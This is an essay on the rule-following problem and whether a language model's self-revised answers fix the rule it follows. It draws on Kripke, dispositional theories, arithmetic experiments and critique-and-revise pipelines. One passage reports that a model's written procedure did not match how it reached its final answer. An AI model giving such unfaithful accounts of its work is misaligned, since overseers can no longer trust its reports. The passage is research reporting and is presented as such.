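# Whether a language model's revised answers define the rule it follows

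## Rules, dispositions and the problem of mistakes

Philosophers use the term rule-following for the problem of what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. Someone who adds numbers has only ever added finitely many of them, and has got some of the answers wrong. Many rules fit her record of answers, and because of the wrong ones, addition may not even be the best fit. Some philosophers reply that her rule is the one her answers would fit once she had corrected them, so slips on the first try don't count. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now answer questions, criticise their answers and rewrite them, often with no person involved. One could therefore treat a model's rewritten answers as these philosophers treat a person's corrected ones, and say that they define the rule the model follows. No published work seems to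 make that connection outright, so it is an inference, and each step needs checking.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model answered each problem, then received it again with its own answer and an instruction to refine that answer. It got no calculator, no search results and no hint about whether its first answer was right. It replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 44 problems, and a wrong answer with a right one on 381.

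In each of the 44 cases, the model produced the right number, received it back, and produced a different number. Either answer could show the rule it was following. If the first answer does, the revision was a slip. If the revised answer does, the first answer was a slip that happened to match the answer key, and the model was doing something other than the arithmetic the question called for. Choosing whichever answer is right does not settle the matter, because that means consulting the key, which reflects the rule its writers had in mind and not necessarily the model's.

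The *task standard* is the answer key or outside judgment that researchers use to score an answer. The *written rule* is the text of an instruction or principle that someone gives to a model. The *rule followed* is the rule, if there is one, by which the model's own answers count as right or mistaken. These can differ. Suppose a schoolchild's worksheet has the instruction "round to the nearest ten", and she rounds 25 to 20, but the teacher's key has 30. The written rule doesn't specify how to round halves. Her answer is wrong by the task standard, but if the rule she has picked up is to round halves down, then 20 is correct by the rule she follows and 30 would have been a mistake.

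The qualification "if there is one" allows for an argument in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that a machine can produce sums that fit addition without following the rule of addition. According to the argument, following a rule requires a shared practice in which other people can evaluate and correct what one does. Anyone who accepts this will think the question about the 44 problems has no answer.

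### Addition and quaddition

The best-known version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which draws it out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, with ⊕ for the new function:

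x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Everything she has done with the plus sign fits quaddition exactly as well as it fits addition. Quaddition is one of infinitely many *bent rules*, which agree with the ordinary rule in many cases and differ from it in others.

The sceptic grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that she remembers everything she ever did or thought. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, 125 is correct in the arithmetical sense whatever anyone means by "+", but the sceptic disputes whether it is correct in the metalinguistic sense, which depends on what *she* means by "+". The GSM8K answer key establishes only arithmetical correctness. Kripke thinks the sceptic's suggestion is wild and surely false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks what that fact could be.

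She can't answer the sceptic by quoting an instruction. If she says that she always added by counting out one heap of marbles, then another, then the two together, the sceptic will ask how she knows that by "count" she meant counting, and not a procedure that gives different results for heaps of 57 or more. Any instruction she offers consists of more words, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those. Nor can a written rule settle which rule a language model follows, because the text can't determine how it should be applied.

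### What someone would say

A natural reply is that what she has done is too little to go on, and that we should look at what she would do. A disposition is how a person or system would respond in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would shatter if someone dropped it. On the simple dispositional account, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer "x + y" questions with the sum, and to mean quaddition is to be disposed to answer them with the result of quaddition. Our adder was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked, so on this account she meant addition.

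Kripke raised three difficulties for the view that a person's dispositions determine which rule she follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the responses to them. One difficulty is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to add them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than a function that matches it for smaller numbers and gives 5 for these. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, and what such a creature would say tells us little about the actual person.

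Another difficulty is normativity. A disposition is a fact about what someone will say. But if she means addition, she *ought* to say 125, even when she is tired and would say 115. Kripke thought nearly all objections to the dispositional account came down to this one, though philosophers still argue over whether meaning involves the kind of "ought" he had in mind.

Error is the most important difficulty for models that revise their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who systematically fails to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. But on the simple dispositional account, her rule is whatever function matches her dispositions, which is addition without carrying. Under that function, 28 is the right answer, so her failure to carry never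 counts as a mistake.

The *error objection* is that if dispositions fix the rule, a systematic mistake becomes correct by definition. Smith's bent rule is also rather hard to notice. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 need no carry, so on a short quiz her answers might look like anybody else's.

The obvious repair is to ignore answers that people give in bad conditions. Jared Warren, for example, proposes counting only situations in which the person is clear-headed, neither drunk nor exhausted. That handles the tired evening, but it seems not to help with Smith, who drops the 1 when sober and well rested. The simple account also leaves out the fact that Smith would presumably cross out 28 and write 38 if someone pointed to the missing 1. The correction account starts from this fact and defines the rule a person follows as the one that fits the answers they would settle on after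 correction.

### Dispositions in a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) describes such a model as essentially a probability distribution over what comes after the prompt. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher settings, less likely tokens have a greater chance of being picked.

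So the counterpart of Smith's disposition is a conditional probability. For the first answer it is

P(answer | question)

and for the revised answer it is

P(answer | question, first answer, request to review).

A model's disposition to give its first answer differs from its disposition to give a revised one, and the model has both the whole time. Smith may learn something when she rechecks her sum, but a model's learned parameters don't change between its first answer and its revised one. The second prompt brings out a disposition that was already there. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain failed revisions in much the same way, arguing that a request for review adds to the prompt and can move the output away from the best answer to the original question.

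Small changes in the prompt can bring out opposite dispositions. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), researchers asked a model for 1 + 1 and inserted "The answer is 3" as though the model had written it. The model ended its turn without correcting the error. When they put the same words in the user's message, the model corrected the answer to 2. On a simple dispositional account, it is hard to avoid the odd conclusion that the model follows one rule of addition for its own sums and another for other people's.

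The prompt can affect value scores more than the choice of model does. *EigenBench* (2025) reports scores for five models, each under five different persona instructions. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance and the model for 21. These percentages describe value scores and shouldn't be carried over to arithmetic. Still, anyone who wants to infer a model's rule from its dispositions has to decide which prompts count, and the probabilities don't determine which ones do. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also points out that the outputs researchers sample don't uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

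The error objection applies directly to language models. On GSM8K, 1,089 of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were wrong by the task standard. If the model's dispositions when first asked determine its rule, and these answers reflect those dispositions, then all 1,089 were correct by that rule.

How serious this problem is depends on the kind of mistake. Some models resemble Smith. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that models tend to add correctly when looking one digit ahead is enough to settle the carry, and often fail otherwise. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to commit to the hundreds digit before it writes the tens. In 142 + 285 that is easy, because 4 + 8 produces a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255 the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units carry. Because such errors are tied so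 closely to the form of the problem, a dispositionalist could count them as correct applications of a different rule.

Other mistakes look more random. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025), on 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Many of the errors were unneeded or missing carries in columns where the digits summed to exactly 9 or exactly 10. These slips looked roughly independent of one another, so if the chance of a slip is p at each such column, a problem with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 percent and 15 such columns, the model would get the whole sum right only 46 percent of the time, but the correct sum would still be its most likely answer. A dispositionalist could then say that the most likely answer shows the rule and the rest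 is noise, but could not say the same about Smith.

But that rescue assumes that the right answer to each sum is the model's likeliest one. Bie and colleagues found the coin-flip pattern by pooling different problems, so it doesn't show whether a model that gets a given sum wrong would get it wrong again if asked tomorrow. If it would, the wrong answer is the likeliest one for that sum. GPT-5's errors were also partly systematic. It did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

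The standard for a correct answer could come from something other than the dispositions themselves. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that what counts as success for a model's disposition depends on the training that stabilised it. During training, an algorithm compares the model's guess with the word that came next and adjusts the model when the guess was wrong. A model can then make mistakes by failing to do what its training rewarded. But the training examples are finite, like the sums of Kripke's adder, and any finite list of rewarded sums fits some other rule as well as it fits addition.

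### Adding longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that a model's training data are like the adder's past sums, and that success on examples the model has seen does not establish which rule governs the next one. Success on more, harder examples does not establish it either, because that only makes the finite list longer. They also consider the dispositional reply, that training gives a model probabilities for sums that were not in its training data. They respond, as Kripke's sceptic would, by asking what shows that these are *plus* dispositions and not *quus* dispositions.

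Their experiment replaces the limit of 57 in Kripke's story with a limit of n digits. They fine-tuned six small pretrained models on 50,000 additions each, using numbers of up to n digits, and tested them on numbers within that limit, one or two digits over it, and three or four digits over it. Each test had 2,000 problems, the models always gave their most likely output, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The figures are averages over three training runs. The last column shows results for versions of the same models to which the researchers added components for representing numbers.

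| Model | n (digits) | Within range | 1–2 digits beyond | 3–4 digits beyond | 3–4 beyond, with number machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

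Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at addition drops from 94 percent to about 0.1 percent when the numbers are only one or two digits longer. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had the rule of addition should also add longer numbers correctly, or at worst get gradually less reliable. They don't claim that the drop is inevitable. Giving Qwen3-0.6B a way to track which digits line up, with no instructions about carrying, raised its score on the longest numbers from zero to 34.2 percent.

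These are small models, trained for the purpose, and the largest has seven billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The argument doesn't depend on them, however. Had every model scored 100 percent at four digits beyond its range, the sceptic would have asked about the fifth. Failure is somewhat more informative than success here, since it shows that Llama-3.2-1B is not disposed to give sums beyond 15 digits. But, as with Smith, we still can't tell whether the model follows a bent rule with a break at 15 digits, or follows addition and can't cope with long numerals. Barman and colleagues concede that their tests don't fully separate the ability to represent a long number from the ability to apply the procedure to it.

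In another experiment, the researchers put the rule in the prompt by giving larger models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. They asked the models to write out every intermediate state before the answer. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums out of 100 right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. On 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 correct sums at five digits to none at 35.

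One of Qwen3-32B's answers shows how much the written rule, the rule followed and the task standard can differ. The problem was 55900 + 40560. At each step the model removed the last digits of the two numbers, as the procedure required, but recorded a 0 in the running answer whatever the digits were. Its final recorded state would have returned 100000. On the answer line it wrote 96460, which is correct and so meets the task standard. The written rule was in the prompt from the start, but the model did not reach 96460 by the steps it had just written out.

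## How readiness to accept correction is supposed to fix a rule

Smith's disposition to write 28 for 19 + 19 is a *first-order disposition*. Her disposition to correct the 28 to 38 when she checks her work is a *second-order disposition*. She has both at once, even if she never checks a sum. According to the correction account, her second-order dispositions determine which rule she follows.

For any given sum, let f be the answer Smith would give first, and let r(a) be the answer she would leave on the page after going over an answer a. An answer is settled if going over it changes nothing, so that r(a) = a. For 19 + 19:

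f = 28

r(28) = 38

r(38) = 38

Her settled answer is 38. The rule she follows is the function that gives her settled answer for every sum, and she has made a mistake whenever her first answer differs from her settled one. So she could drop the carried 1 every day for forty years and still mean addition, which was impossible on the simple dispositional account.

Suppose Smith has a sister who gives the same first answers but never changes any of them. When someone points to the missing 1, she says that this is how one adds. For her, r(28) = 28, so on the correction account she follows addition without carrying, and 28 is correct by her rule. That isn't absurd, though it may sound too generous. If she stuck to 28 while looking at 38 marbles she had just counted, we would probably wonder whether she means addition at all.

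A harder case is a Smith who catches the missing 1 in short sums but overlooks it in twelve-digit sums, however often she checks. Her settled answers match addition for short numbers but not for long ones, so she seems to be following a rule other than addition. The error objection therefore still applies to any error that checking doesn't catch.

### Answers one would accept

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, offers a way to handle long sums. A person who adds column by column could, given enough time, answer a sum of any length by repeating the same steps. Blackburn takes "the answer I would accept" to be the answer this repetition would produce, even if she is not disposed to go on for a trillion columns. He calls the notion doubly dispositional because it concerns what she would accept if she repeated procedures she is already disposed to use.

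He then extends the idea to mistakes. Someone who calculates is disposed to give answers, but she can also be disposed to withdraw them and put others in their place. Blackburn suggests that by "+" she means the function that fits these extended dispositions. An answer fits them if and only if:

(i) she is disposed to give it and to retain it after investigation, or

(ii) she would accept it if she repeated, some number of times, procedures she is disposed to use, even if she is not disposed to repeat them that often.

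Smith's 28 fails condition (i), because she would not retain it. Condition (ii) may help with the twelve-digit sum. If she carries correctly whenever she checks a short sum, repeating that procedure along all twelve columns would give the true sum. But she is also disposed to use her careless procedure, and repeating that would give a wrong answer. Blackburn doesn't specify which of her procedures counts.

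The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, more basically, that using a procedure is already following a rule. We can't assume that Smith follows a rule when we are trying to find out from her dispositions which rule she follows. The same objection seems to apply to "investigation". Suppose Kripke's adder writes 125 for 68 + 57, checks it, replaces it with 5, and keeps the 5. She introduced an error if she was checking by addition, but corrected one if she was checking by quaddition. Blackburn could avoid the problem by describing the investigation without mentioning rules, for instance as another five minutes of looking at the page and writing, but he would then need to explain why what she writes in those five minutes matters more than what she wrote before.

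Blackburn also doubts that anyone could follow a bent rule without showing it elsewhere. A bricklayer told to add bricks to a stack two at a time might take this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and four after that. He may react differently to the instruction from the start, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks. Likewise, someone who replaced 125 with 5 would presumably behave oddly when counting her change.

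Machines give fewer clues of this kind. Blackburn compares two calculating machines with identical hardware. An engineer meant one to add but made a mistake in the wiring, so it computes a bent function. Someone designed the other to compute that same function. Their dispositions are the same, which suggests to Blackburn that the standard of correctness comes from outside the machine. He thinks a dispositional account can still work if it covers more than the disposition to give answers.

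A pocket calculator has no disposition to take back an answer. Llama-3.1-8B replaced hundreds of its GSM8K answers, so in this respect a language model is more like Smith than like a calculator. This leaves open whether the model was withdrawing its earlier answers or only producing more of them.

### Correcting oneself without a reason

Paul Horwich's dispositional theory of meaning also relies on a disposition to self-correct. He uses it to answer the objection that dispositions give a speaker no rational guidance. Someone who means addition and answers 125 doesn't seem to be guessing. On Martin Kusch's reading of Kripke, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whatever makes it true that she means addition must also guide her to the answer and give her a way to defend it. A bare disposition to say 125 does neither. A disposition to self-correct at least appears to do better,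 because a person who has it treats an answer such as 28 as wrong and doesn't merely produce another number.

But the complaint applies to the correction too. Crossing out 28 and writing 38 is one more thing Smith is disposed to do. If she had no reason for her first answer, a disposition to replace it doesn't supply one. A thermostat switches the heating off after a room gets too warm, and nobody thinks it has a reason to. Lane argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that regular behaviour isn't enough for following a rule, and that one must act partly because one is aware of the rule and that departures from it are mistakes.

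It isn't clear that any account could satisfy this demand. Barry Stroud argues that the search for something to guide a speaker's use of words leads to a regress, just as the adder's appeal to counting does. The demand also goes beyond the question of which rule Smith follows. Blackburn concedes that dispositions can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule, but thinks they can provide standards for selecting the function someone means. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, asks what remains to explain once dispositions select the right answer in every case. He allows that a non-circular account of how a person would ideally respond might capture the "ought" as well.

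Selection would be enough for the 44 GSM8K problems on which the model abandoned a correct answer. If the model's settled answers determined a function, we could see which of its two answers to each problem fitted that function, even if the model had no reason for either.

### Knowing all the relevant facts

Smith has everything she needs to find her mistake, but many mistakes come from missing information. In Boghossian's example, someone sees a horsey-looking cow on a dark night and calls it a horse. She could keep looking without changing her answer. On the simple dispositional account, her word "horse" therefore means *horse or cow*. We want to say that it means *horse* and that she has made a mistake.

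Johnson and Nado, in *Actual vs. counterfactual dispositional metasemantics*, defend an account, first sketched in 2014, that handles this case. A word means whatever the speaker would be disposed to apply it to if she had all the relevant information. A speaker who calls a cow a "horse" in the dark would take the word back if she had a torch and a closer look, so her word never applied to cows. We can define relevant information as any information that would change how she applies the word, which means she has all of it when no further information would change how she applies it.

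The definition is less helpful for Smith. It's hard to name a fact about 19 + 19 that she lacks, except that it equals 38. If we count that as relevant information, we are asking what she would say after someone told her the answer. She would also have to understand the sentence "19 + 19 is 38", which contains the sign whose meaning is in question. We could show her 38 marbles instead, but then we would need to explain why counting marbles bears on what she means by "+".

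A speaker who knew every relevant fact might also have dropped most of today's vocabulary, as chemists dropped "phlogiston", their word for a substance they once thought burning things gave off. Most of our words would then refer to nothing. Another objection is that Johnson and Nado's account leaves meanings indeterminate, because the order in which a speaker learns the facts, or the point at which she stops changing her mind, could affect the result. They reply to both objections by revising the account to appeal to actual dispositions instead of counterfactual ones.

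Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, makes an objection that seems to apply to every version of the correction account. Suppose someone sees a horse in the distance and calls it a cow because she has the wrong idea of what cows look like. If her dispositions make "cow" mean *horse or cow* for her, she was right, and learning what cows look like gives her no reason to change her mind. She has a reason only if she meant *cow* all along. In the same way, a missing 1 is a reason to write 38 only for someone who was already trying to add with carrying. Smith's readiness to accept the correction would then result from what she means, so it couldn't be what makes her mean it.

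A defender of the correction account can answer part of this. If the person would change her mind on learning more, then her first-order dispositions never settled that she meant *horse or cow*, so she never withdrew a correct statement. But the defender still has to explain why learning what cows look like makes her take back the word "cow". The natural explanation is that she meant *cow*, which is the fact the defender was trying to explain.

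### Correction by other people

Kripke himself considers the suggestion that someone who makes systematic mistakes would eventually give the right answer after others corrected her. He replies that some people cannot be taught and will persist in their error, as Smith's sister does.

He also asks what counts as correction. If it means that other people reject the answers that don't fit her rule and offer ones that do, we have to know her rule before we can say what a correction is. If any intervention counts, right or wrong, then other people can talk a suggestible person out of her right answers just as they can talk a teachable person out of her wrong ones, so the answers she ends up with won't show which function she meant.

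Requiring most people to agree on the correction would not solve the problem, because it removes individual slips but leaves the mistakes that people share. Boghossian points out that if a horsey-looking cow can fool one person on a dark night, it can fool 17,000 people just like her. They would all approve of her calling it a horse.

Another option is to appeal to ideal conditions and say that Smith means addition because she would give the sum if she had unlimited attention, memory and patience. Kripke thought such claims were science fiction. Jerry Fodor replied, as Boghossian reports, that scientists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if ideal gases existed. Boghossian finds this reply fair but adds that only some idealizations are legitimate. For example, a tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were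 much bigger and faster.

Kripke has a stronger argument, which Berg quotes. Smith may well give the sum under ideal conditions, but she would do so *because* she means addition. If she means addition without carrying, unlimited attention would make her write 28 more reliably. We can't tell what she would do under ideal conditions without already knowing which rule she follows. According to this *circularity objection*, nobody can specify the right conditions of correction without naming the rule that the conditions are meant to fix.

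Boghossian thinks that Kripke assumed too quickly that no one could find suitable conditions, and he supplies an argument for that claim. The conditions would have to exclude every error, and we would have to describe them without mentioning meaning or belief. But almost anything can cause a mistaken judgment, given the right background beliefs. Someone may mistake a currawong (an Australian bird) for a magpie because she believes that magpies look like that, or that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. The conditions would have to exclude all such beliefs, which seem to be endless. To exclude them without mentioning their content, we would need a non-semantic account of what it is to have a belief with a given content, and anyone who had that account would no longer need the dispositional theory.

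The argument is strongest for words like "magpie". Background beliefs have less influence on short sums, but they still have some. For example, Smith's sister might refuse to carry digits because a teacher once told her not to.

### Normal situations

Warren's 2020 account is the most detailed recent attempt to specify the right conditions without circularity. It doesn't require anyone to withdraw an answer, so it isn't a correction account. But a correction account needs similar conditions, because people also change their answers when they are drunk, exhausted or frightened.

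Warren calls a situation *normal* if nothing inside or outside the person interferes with her general cognitive functioning. A disposition is *general* if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of the relevant situations. It is *stable* if the share of deviating answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts. If Ludwig, the adder in Warren's paper, would stably answer 125 to 68 + 57 in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, then 125 is the correct answer by Ludwig's rule.

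*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) explains how Warren builds on Blackburn's idea to handle enormous numbers. Ludwig would die before he finished adding them, but for each column he is disposed to carry out that column's step. Together these dispositions amount to a *composite disposition* to give the sum. Warren can explain slips the same way. If Ludwig forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step, he has made a mistake, because in normal situations he is disposed to carry it there.

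Warren may not be able to define normal situations without circularity. Berg notes that people would answer differently without oxygen, yet we don't think of oxygen as interfering with their thinking. Warren appeals to the circumstances in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved, which included oxygen. Berg has doubts about this reply but doesn't press them. It seems reasonable for people, but language models didn't evolve, so anyone applying it to them would have to substitute something else for evolution, such as the conditions of their training.

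The more serious difficulty is a dilemma, which Lane illustrates with Gertrude. She sometimes answers with one more than the sum, sometimes rolls her eyes, and sneezes whenever she hears "57". If the conditions are too loose, her rule has to include the sneezing. If we tighten them to exclude everything except the sum, we have used addition to define what she means by "+". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the second half of the dilemma against Warren. For each of the infinitely many bent rules, we can suppose that Ludwig follows it and answers incorrectly when he gives the sum. The Encyclopedia asks how describing Ludwig as sober and well rested could exclude all of these possibilities.

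Warren could reply that meaning addition simply *is* having the right dispositions in normal situations, so a person with those dispositions can't secretly mean something else. That reply would be consistent, but it would require him to hold that nobody makes mistakes in normal situations. He doesn't hold this, and he admits that his conditions may not exclude every interfering factor. Berg asks what such a mistake would be a mistake relative to. It can't be relative to Ludwig's dispositions in normal situations, because those are meant to set the standard. So Warren must either say that Smith, sober and well rested, is right to answer 28, or accept a standard that doesn't come from the dispositions he has described.

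Berg also shows that the same answers can be stable by the standard of more than one rule. Suppose that Ludwig answers the same sum over and over and always gives 125. A bent rule might require quaddition on every attempt whose number is prime, and addition on all the others. Ludwig breaks this rule on 168 of his first 1,000 attempts (about 17 percent) and on 78,498 of his first million (about 8 percent). The share keeps falling towards zero because primes become rarer, so his answers are stable by the standard of the bent rule too. Repeating a question many times can remove random slips, but it can't by itself exclude every bent rule.

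Second-order dispositions may let the correction account escape Berg's dilemma. Ludwig's mistakes in normal situations could be the answers he would withdraw. But he can also make mistakes when he checks, and the dilemma then arises for the answers he keeps.

Guardo similarly asks of any dispositional theory why some of a person's dispositions should determine what she means when others don't. For the correction account, the question is why Smith's answer after checking should count for more than her answer before it. We can't reply that the later answer is more often right, because that assumes she means addition. A better reply, which doesn't assume this, is that Smith ranks the answers herself, since she gives up 28 for 38 and wouldn't give up 38 for 28. But if she were exhausted, she might well give up 38 for 28, so the reply depends on the conditions under which she ranks them.

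Henry Jackman has proposed instead that all of a person's dispositions together determine what she means. Smith's dispositions to count marbles, give change and teach her children would then all bear on whether 28 was a slip. This makes it less arbitrary to discount how she answered on one tired evening. But the proposal doesn't settle how to weigh dispositions that conflict, as some of Smith's do.

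### What counts as a correction

These arguments suggest that a change of answer must meet three conditions before it can help fix the speaker's rule. None of the philosophers above lists them together, so the list is an inference from what they say.

The correction has to come from the speaker's own standard. If a teacher keeps Smith in detention until she writes 38, her answer shows what the teacher means by "+". A better test is to suggest several answers to her. If she accepts 38 and refuses 48, something about Smith selects between them. If she accepts any number suggested, she is the suggestible person in Kripke's argument. Other people can still help, by pointing to the missing 1 or handing someone a torch, as long as they leave the decision to her.

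Deference to experts is harder to classify. Berg describes a speaker who calls both elms and beeches "elms" but agrees that the word applies to only one kind of tree. The speaker would presumably let a botanist correct her. Berg thinks the standard then lies outside the speaker, so a purely dispositional theory fails. One could answer that the speaker has made the botanist's standard her own, but we would still have to look at both of them to find out which trees the speaker means.

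The change must also be a response to a mistake. Suppose Smith adds 10 to any answer when someone asks whether she is sure. She changes 28 to 38, which meets the task standard, but she also changes her correct answer to 22 + 13 from 35 to 45. Her change to 38 had nothing to do with the missing 1. Someone correcting her sums would replace the 28 and leave the 35 alone.

A defender has to describe the mistakes Smith responds to without defining them as answers that break her rule, or the account would be circular again. This is easy for addition, where one such mistake is a column that adds up to more than 9 with no 1 carried to the next. It would be much harder for a word like "fair" or "harmful", where people disagree about what would make an answer mistaken.

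Finally, the result has to be stable in Blackburn's sense, meaning that the speaker keeps it after investigation. If Smith changed 38 back to 28 the next time she looked, and then back to 38, she would have no settled answer, and so under the correction account she would have no rule for that sum. Stability isn't sufficient, since her sister's 28 never changes either. Blackburn's sense of stability also differs from Warren's, which concerns repeated attempts from scratch. Someone might answer 38 on every new attempt but abandon it whenever she reviews it.

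Both kinds of stability depend on what counts as giving the same answer again. Lane objects that dispositional theories take this for granted, although whether two marks are the same sign is itself a question about rules. In arithmetic, researchers can agree to treat "38" and "thirty-eight" as one answer, but they are then applying their own rule, not the speaker's.

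## How critique-and-revise pipelines work

A language model usually reviews an answer because a program, called a pipeline, sends the answer back to it with a request for review. The model's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

The basic loop has four steps. Let x be the request, yₜ the answer after t revisions, and cₜ the critique of that answer.

1. Give the model x. It returns a first answer, y₀.
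2. Give the model x, the current answer yₜ and a prompt that asks for a critique. It returns cₜ.
3. Apply a stopping rule to the critique and the number of rounds so far. If the rule applies, return yₜ and end.
4. Give the model x, yₜ, cₜ and a prompt that asks for a revision. It returns yₜ₊₁. Go back to step 2.

The same model performs steps 1, 2 and 4, and only the prompt changes. This is called *intrinsic self-correction* when the model receives no new information from outside, such as a calculator's result or an answer key. The stopping rule can be simple. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of stopping after a set number of rounds and stopping once output quality levels off.

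In the notation from Smith's sums, f is y₀, and r(a) is the answer that one round of the loop returns when it starts from a.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tasks were to solve GSM8K word problems, reply in a conversation, speed up a program, make code easier to read, reverse the sentiment of a review, invent an acronym for a title, and write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words.

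The models had no special training in critiquing and revising answers. They relied on prompts with worked examples, many of which the researchers wrote by hand. Each example critique had to point to a particular passage and propose a particular change. In one mathematics example, the task is to find the price of one cup when twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each. The first solution, a short program, sets the price of a cup equal to the price of a plate. In the example critique, the researchers checked the program block by block, found the lines about the plates correct, and marked the line that prices the cups as wrong. In the revision, they subtracted $1,200 from the $36,000 for the plates and divided the result by 240, which gives $145 per cup.

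Each revision prompt also contained all the earlier answers and critiques for that request, so the model could avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ran for at most four rounds. It could end sooner if the answer met a criterion for the task, such as a review reaching the target sentiment, or if the critique included a signal to stop.

The table gives the scores before and after refinement.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
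|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Speeding up code | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
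| Using all the given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The GSM8K row gives the percentage of problems solved. The rows for sentiment, conversation and acronyms give the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred that version, so they can't be compared with the GSM8K row. The researchers also judged some of the outputs themselves, without knowing which was which, and chose the refined version more often.

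Madaan and colleagues tested whether the models did better only because they had several tries. They had ChatGPT write four separate first answers and compared the refined output with all four. People still preferred the refined one. The critiques also seem to have contributed. When ChatGPT received only generic feedback, its score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and without any feedback it fell to zero. Removing feedback had a much smaller effect on speeding up code, where the score fell from 27.5 to 24.8.

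But most of these tasks don't have right and wrong answers the way sums do. In one of the paper's examples, the loop changes an acronym for "Radio Detecting and Ranging" from RDR to RADAR. RADAR is easier to say, but RDR wasn't wrong the way 28 is wrong for 19 + 19. The sentence-writing task is closer to arithmetic, because a sentence that lacks a required word breaks the instruction. The models gained between 9 and 30 points on that task, perhaps because a missing word is easy to spot.

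On GSM8K, where each problem has a definite right answer, the loop barely improved accuracy. GPT-4 gained 0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,319, which is well within the margin of error. Madaan and colleagues trace this to the critiques. For 94 percent of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. If that figure covers the whole test, ChatGPT must have passed at least three-quarters of its wrong first answers, since about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. This is more surprising because, in the critique prompt's worked example, the model is told that the code contains an error and is asked what it is.

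The researchers then ran the mathematics task again and used the answer key to decide which answers the models would revise. This is *external feedback*, meaning information from a tool, an answer key, a person or another model. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 0.7. The models no longer had to notice that an answer was wrong, but they still had to find the mistake and fix it. Even so, GPT-3.5 corrected only about one in seven of its wrong answers.

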